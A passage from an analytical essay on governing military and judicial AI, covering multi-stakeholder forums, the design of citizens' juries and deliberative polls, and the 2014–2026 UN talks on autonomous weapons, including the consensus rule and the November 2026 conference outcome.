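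The dispute over Claude illustrates step 2. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how his models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Some risks become clear only when both kinds of knowledge are combined. An engineer may know that a model makes mistakes with partly hidden vehicles, while a sergeant knows that every vehicle in the district is under a tarpaulin by noon.

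Step 3 is true but dangerous, because people may accept a worse rule more readily. Flint's residents seem to have done this with their water pipes.

The argument supports giving multi-stakeholder forums a say in setting the limits, but not the final decision. Even a forum that knows a great deal has no right to bind people who never chose it.

### Four complaints about forums

Well-funded participants can capture a forum. Suppose a committee meets one day a month for three years. A company pays an engineer to attend all 36 meetings, and the engineer drafts most of the text. A prisoners' charity sends a volunteer, who attends five. The text will reflect what the company finds convenient, even though nobody has been bribed. Paying the charity's costs and publishing who drafted each clause would help. Choosing participants by lot makes it hard to buy their support, though whoever funds the exercise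 may still get to choose the question.

A forum's mandate is often unclear. In May 2025 the European Dialogue on Internet Governance, an annual conference, held a session on autonomous weapons in connection with the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation. Austria's ambassador to the Council told the audience that the Council had no mandate for defence. Austria had tried and failed to include defence in the Council's AI treaty. Lacking a clear mandate would be a serious fault in a body that claimed to make rules. It matters less for a public discussion, as long as nobody later cites the discussion as authorisation.

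Forums can't enforce their proposals, but the proposals can become binding when somebody with power adopts them, for instance when a ministry writes a voluntary standard into its contracts. The Pentagon showed how effective contracts are for setting rules when Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The most serious objection to multi-stakeholder forums is that elected legislatures already hear experts, represent the public and can pass laws, so a second body looks like a way for people who lost the vote to try again. This is a fair objection to any forum that would overrule a legislature, but it is much weaker against one that advises it, because legislators have limited time and tend to hear most from people who can afford lobbyists. Legislatures can act early without a forum, as France's did with its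 1978 limit on automated decisions in court. However, the US Congress had passed no comparable rule on military AI when the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began.

### How to build one

Suppose a state is considering a program that would release defendants charged with minor offences without a hearing. The legislature decides to consult a forum first and has to make six choices.

The legislature must decide whom to invite to the panel. Judges, police chiefs and software companies would know a lot, but none of the members would have been in jail. Ordinary residents would have no stake in selling the program, but would need somebody to explain it to them. The legislature might reasonably put residents on the panel and call the others as witnesses.

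To select the panel, the state writes to 10,000 households, and 500 people volunteer. These volunteers are probably older and more trusting of official letters than their neighbours, so the organisers draw 40 of them by lot so that the panel matches the population's age, sex, race and education. They should also match the panel to the population on trust in the courts, which they can ask about on the volunteer form. Even a random draw can miss the people who matter most. If 3% of residents have been jailed before a trial, a panel of 40 will include about one of them on average and has a 30% chance of including none. The organisers should therefore reserve a few seats for people who have been jailed before a trial.

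Somebody also has to write the question that a forum will consider. "How should the courts use this program?" assumes that they should use it. The RSA, a British charity, asked a better question in 2018, when it convened a citizens' jury with the AI company DeepMind. It asked under what conditions, if any, automated decision systems are appropriate, which left the jury free to reject them altogether.

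The choice of evidence can determine how the panel votes. It will probably approve the program if it hears that the program is 90% accurate, but probably not if it hears only about a man who attacked his wife after the program released him. Letting supporters and opponents each choose half the witnesses is a sensible precaution. The panel also needs the error rate of the judges who decide these cases now, which neither side may want to supply.

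A unanimity rule gives every panel member a veto and tends to produce sentences that nobody could disagree with. States discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW, a UN convention, decide by consensus. The bail panel would give the legislature much more information if it voted in secret and published the vote count and a dissenting statement.

Finally, the mandate must oblige someone to respond to the recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of France's climate convention, a group of 150 citizens chosen by lot. He rejected three of them almost at once, and parliament later weakened others. An honest mandate would promise only what the government will do. For example, the state's justice minister could have 90 days to accept each recommendation or explain in writing why not.

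### Diplomats, engineers and an arms company

The European session on autonomous weapons is a good example of what a discussion among organisations can do. Austria organised the 75-minute session as part of a series, between workshops in Riyadh and Oslo, to inform the public about talks at the UN. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives the speakers' arguments at length.

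Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and AI, argued that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates and that delegating them to machines extends that practice. He warned democracies against falling behind authoritarian states. Anja Kaspersen of IEEE, an engineers' association with almost half a million members, replied in effect that AI is not just another subordinate, because it reorganises how an army reaches decisions and because a commander's intent is hard to translate into instructions for it. She also pointed out that armies increasingly buy systems assembled from parts already trained by others. A campaigner from Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban on weapons that can't comply with the law of war.

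The disagreement between Tallis and Kaspersen helps explain why people misunderstand each other about human control. An officer who gives an order to a lieutenant can rely on years of shared training to fill in what she left out. If software can't fill in those gaps in the same way, Tallis's comparison of software to a lieutenant doesn't provide the reassurance it is supposed to.

The session produced no vote or recommendation. The speakers agreed that people from many backgrounds should take part in such discussions, which was to be expected because they had all chosen to join one. The panel included diplomats, an arms company, engineers and campaigners, but nobody who spoke as a civilian from a country where such weapons are in use.

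Kaspersen also described work by IEEE that could have more practical effect. IEEE has been writing P3119, a standard for buying AI, and a series of standards on ethical design. The first in the series, number 7000, sets out a process for engineers to identify the people a system will affect, find out what they value, and turn those values into requirements that somebody can check. If a bail program's designers followed it, "defendants should be able to correct mistakes" might become a requirement that the program show each defendant the record it used.

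A standard of this kind is a good way to make people ask the right questions at the right time. It can't settle how many mistaken releases a state should accept, and a company could follow every step and still build something the public doesn't want. Engineers also write most of the text, so the process needs outsiders for questions of value.

### What people think before and after a discussion

Polls are the simplest way to consult the public. In a 2020 Ipsos poll for the campaign against killer robots, 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. But opposition depends on what else people are considering. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz varied the description that Americans read. They became considerably more willing to develop such weapons when they read that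 other countries were doing so, and to use them when that would protect American troops.

People also answer questions about systems they have never heard of. The RSA and the polling company YouGov found in 2018 that only 9% of Britons knew that automated systems played any part in criminal justice, and that about 60% opposed their use there. Those opponents may well be right, but most were giving a first reaction. The experiments with John the bank robber showed that first reactions to machine judges are also somewhat negative.

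A legislature that relies on old opinion research could be following views that the public no longer holds. *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Estonia, draws on focus groups with ordinary citizens and interviews with military experts. Pekarev asked them how a machine's decision about life and death differs from a person's, and who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The discussions and interviews took place in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev thinks that by 2024 people had come to see AI-powered drones as an ordinary part of war, so the same citizens might answer differently today.

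Citizens' juries give people evidence and time to discuss it. In 2019 two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues described the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors generally preferred accuracy. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

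The jurors thus worked out for themselves a distinction that philosophers and lawyers reach through longer arguments. A stroke patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know whether there is something to contest. Thirty-six people are too few to show what Britain thinks, but their answer is more useful to a legislator than a poll showing that most people dislike AI, because the jurors distinguished between its uses.

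James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford runs larger exercises called deliberative polls. The organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. In 2023 the lab and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots online, with a program allocating turns to speak. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations or behave like a person, provided that it told users so. The lab has since taken up AI agents, which raise harder questions because they act for people as well as talking to them.

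Meta could ignore the results, and it has an interest in learning which conditions would make its products acceptable. Neither point is a reason to dismiss the participants' views, but nobody asked them whether Meta should set the limits.

Deliberation can change minds substantially. In a series of deliberative polls that Texan electricity companies held in the 1990s, the proportion of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the companies went on to invest heavily in wind power. People may hold more firmly to a belief that no machine should decide to kill than to their views on energy bills. A deliberative poll could help to show whether they do, because it could separate two kinds of objection that an ordinary survey records as the same "no". Objections based on performance should weaken when people learn that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers,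 but objections based on principle should not.

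## The attempt to agree limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, which makes this the longest-running international attempt to limit what machines may decide. A conference there in November 2026 could have started negotiations on a treaty, but delegates decided to keep working on a text until 2028 and left open whether it will be binding.

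### Who decides in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each restricting a kind of weapon and binding only the states that choose to join it. The protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people, among others. The most recent, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003.

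The convention has 128 parties. Their delegates, mostly diplomats and military lawyers, normally meet once a year and hold a longer review conference about every five years. Between these meetings, a "group of governmental experts" does the detailed work, and any party may send people to it. Other countries, international bodies, the Red Cross and campaigners can attend as observers and usually speak, but they have no part in the decision. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that some states have tried to exclude campaigners from certain sessions.

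The parties decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes unless a party objects. A delegate who thinks it is a bad idea can let it pass by staying silent. The expert group follows the same rule, so a state that doesn't want a treaty can block the agenda, the experts' draft, or the parties' adoption of that draft.

The parties have banned a weapon by consensus before. In 1995 they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, before such weapons came into wide use, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. But none of them was relying on blinding lasers to win a war, and armies now have much higher hopes for autonomous drones.

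### From an informal meeting to a draft text

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following spring. They set up the expert group at their 2016 review conference, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Two of them are that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and that people must stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability can't pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and don't specify how much human control is enough. At the next review conference, in 2021, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

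Governments that had lost patience with the CCW talks in Geneva turned to the UN General Assembly, where 193 states vote and none has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution, in 2024, led to consultations in New York. These resolutions put pressure on the Geneva talks but can't force the CCW's parties to act.

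In 2023, the CCW's parties responded to the pressure by giving the expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument here can be anything from a treaty to a list of suggestions. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

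The draft has two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. The second would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting what they may attack, the area they cover and how long they operate. The prohibition is narrower than the one the Red Cross wants, which would cover every autonomous weapon that targets people. It also adds little to existing law, since using such a weapon is already illegal. The second tier would change more. Commanders are already supposed to take care, but it is hard to prove that they didn't. A breach of a fixed limit, such as a drone searching for six hours when the rule allows one, would be much easier to prove.

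The draft does not cover programs that only recommend targets, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. SIPRI points out that including them could reopen the argument over how to define an autonomous weapon.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research. In between, the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and went ahead without the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. The review conference then had to decide what to do with the experts' work.

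### The conference of November 2026

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes several proposals that were circulating by then. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the question, proposed 30 days spread over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline, and said states should reject any mandate that didn't aim at a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

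On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023.

Russia objected to the agenda as soon as the conference opened on Monday 16 November. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto, according to Politico's reporting, cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States then proposed discussing optional guidelines for five more years. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported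 an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

The conference was due to end on Friday. In the last hours, countries that wanted a treaty, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, softened their demands, fearing they would go home with nothing. Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early on Saturday, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

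The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text and recommend what form it should take. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the parties put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. A state that dislikes the result can object in 2028.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Seven countries, which JURIST lists as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the case for a binding protocol. Most participating governments agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

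Both statements are true. Every party accepted in 2019 that existing law applies, so Russia's point was not new. But a law can apply to a weapon and still give very little guidance about it. Commanders must take precautions to spare civilians, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether this duty forbids sending a swarm after tanks that scattered 20 minutes ago. A protocol could settle some of these questions before a war starts. Russia would have had a better argument if it had shown that the general rules already produce clear answers in such cases, or that specific rules would soon be out of date.

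There is a reasonable case for the American preference for voluntary norms. Guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty when the technology changes, and an army may be franker about its weapons when it isn't negotiating its own legal obligations. Guidelines are also supposed to be quicker to agree, so it is odd to ask for five years to discuss them.

The Red Cross, with support from the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo, wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Hinds told Foulkes (2026), in NPR's *Killer robots*, that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". This is an objection of principle, and neither the American nor the Russian position addresses it. Hinds also objected that nobody can hold a machine accountable, but a good law on responsibility would deal with much of that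 problem.

Stop Killer Robots complained that the delay puts civilians at risk. Foulkes reports that the UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. But people still control those drones remotely, so the treaty that campaigners wanted would not have saved most of the victims. The case for hurrying is that rules are easier to agree before armies depend on a weapon, as the lasers suggest.

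### Was it a step forward?

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement".

From 2023 the experts were to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are to elaborate the instrument itself. That is some progress, because the result should be a document that states could sign and not just a list of what it might contain. But calling the progress "significant" somewhat overstates it, because the document's legal force is as uncertain as it was in 2023 and the experts must still agree on every word.

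Thöni is more convincing about the alternative. The expert group's old mandate ran out in 2026. If the treaty's supporters had taken Stop Killer Robots' advice and refused anything weaker than a protocol, the group would probably have had no mandate, and the supporters would have had to start again in another forum. Whether that would have been worse depends on how good the other forums are.

### A 28% chance

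Consensus among the 128 parties is hard to reach even when each is very likely to agree. If each party has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99^128, or about 28%, so the proposal would fail nearly three times out of four. If a vote with a two-thirds majority (86 parties) were enough, the proposal would be practically certain to pass.

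| Each party's chance of accepting | Chance of consensus | Chance of a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 88% | Practically certain |
| 99% | 28% | Practically certain |
| 95% | 0.1% | Practically certain |
| 75% | Practically none | About 98% |

Governments don't decide independently, though. Allies consult one another, and many small delegations follow their region. If all 128 parties moved as a single bloc, the chance of consensus would be 99% again. Whether a government objects also depends on whether it expects others to. A government that is uneasy about a treaty can stay quiet and look cooperative if it expects Russia to object, while one that finds itself the only objector late in an overnight session may decide that holding out isn't worth it.

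Giving every party the same 99% chance of accepting is even less realistic. Most parties to the CCW would readily accept a treaty mandate, but a few would almost certainly refuse. If Russia has a 5% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus can't be more than 5%, however enthusiastic the other 127 are. Another 20 supporters would make no difference unless they could put pressure on the most reluctant state.

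The calculation also assumes a fixed proposal, but diplomats keep changing the text until nobody objects, so they nearly always agree on something. In November they reached agreement by replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" and leaving out the legal status. A consensus rule therefore tends to produce a weak agreement rather than none.

The failure in November is evidence about Russia's and America's interests, and about the rule that lets one government block a proposal. It isn't evidence that the limit is unworkable or mistaken, because one government could block a ban on torture robots in the same way, or a bad treaty that 127 governments supported.

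The votes in favour are also limited evidence for the merits of restrictions, because a country with no prospect of building autonomous weapons gives up nothing by voting to restrict them. The number of supporters also depends on what states are asked to support. The resolution that 163 states supported called for negotiations on an "instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and JURIST describes that figure as including states that were merely open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they would still make up at least two-thirds of its parties.

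Over three years of drafting, officials from countries that disagree about much else managed to describe what an autonomous weapon is and to sort possible rules into two tiers. This is decent evidence that somebody could write a workable limit, but not that armies would obey it.

### Taking the issue elsewhere

The day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute said in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that campaigners must take the issue to another forum. The obvious candidate is the General Assembly, which could call a conference that adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote.

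SIPRI warns that an agreement on autonomous weapons would have limited effect if the big military powers stayed out. Many states regard the consensus rule as an advantage for this reason. The CCW is one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control. Parallel processes might also duplicate one another's work or reach incompatible results.

This is a serious worry, but the CCW's advantage is easy to exaggerate. The other parties need Russia's consent to adopt a protocol, but Russia could then decline to join it, just as it could decline to join a General Assembly treaty. Keeping the talks in Geneva gives the other parties a chance to persuade Russia, which they have had since 2014.

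States have twice before bypassed the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the UN, and they signed it in Ottawa in 1997. A decade later, CCW talks on cluster munitions stalled soon after the weapons were used in Lebanon, and Norway led a similar process that produced a ban in 2008.

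| | How states agreed it | Binding on those who join? | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Willing states, outside the UN | Yes | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Willing states, outside the UN | Yes | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | General Assembly vote, after consensus failed | Yes | Russia, India; the United States signed but never ratified |
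| REAIM summits, from 2023 | Governments endorse a statement | No | Russia |

More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have affected some countries that stayed out. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, although it had started to cut back before the treaty existed. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, when the weapons had become an embarrassment and orders had largely stopped.

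This influence has proved fragile. Russia has used both kinds of weapon heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and in 2024 agreed to send anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They had promised not to use a weapon that Russia had never given up, and they kept the promise only while they felt safe. To their credit, they left openly instead of laying mines in secret, so they evidently thought the treaty bound them.

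An autonomous weapons treaty without the main powers would probably face this problem sooner. Generals could give up landmines without expecting to lose a war, but many of them expect autonomy to be decisive. Compliance is also harder to check. An inspector can recognize an anti-personnel mine in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army might remove the approval step overnight by changing the drone's software.

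However, much of the landmine treaty's benefit came from countries that were never great powers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons may have a similar benefit. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Foulkes that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy for criminals and armed groups to buy or build. Even without the United States and Russia, a treaty among a hundred countries could oblige them to control exports and prosecute dealers, though it would do little to protect people from American or Russian drones.

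Non-binding agreements have not kept all the major powers involved either. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands began in 2023 and South Korea continued in 2024, invite companies and researchers as well as governments. This makes them more inclusive than the CCW, though SIPRI observes that the comparison may be unfair because REAIM has no authority to make law. China declined to endorse the 2024 statement. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and China and the United States did not.

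The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, suggests how supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the next two years. Governments drafted it at a UN conference that, like the expert group, required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it on the last day, in March 2013. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. If the expert group has a good draft by 2028 and one or two states veto it, the others could also take it to the General Assembly. American and Russian lawyers would already have argued over the details, which would have some value even if neither country signed. But this would work only if supporters refused to keep weakening the draft to win over a government that does not intend to agree.
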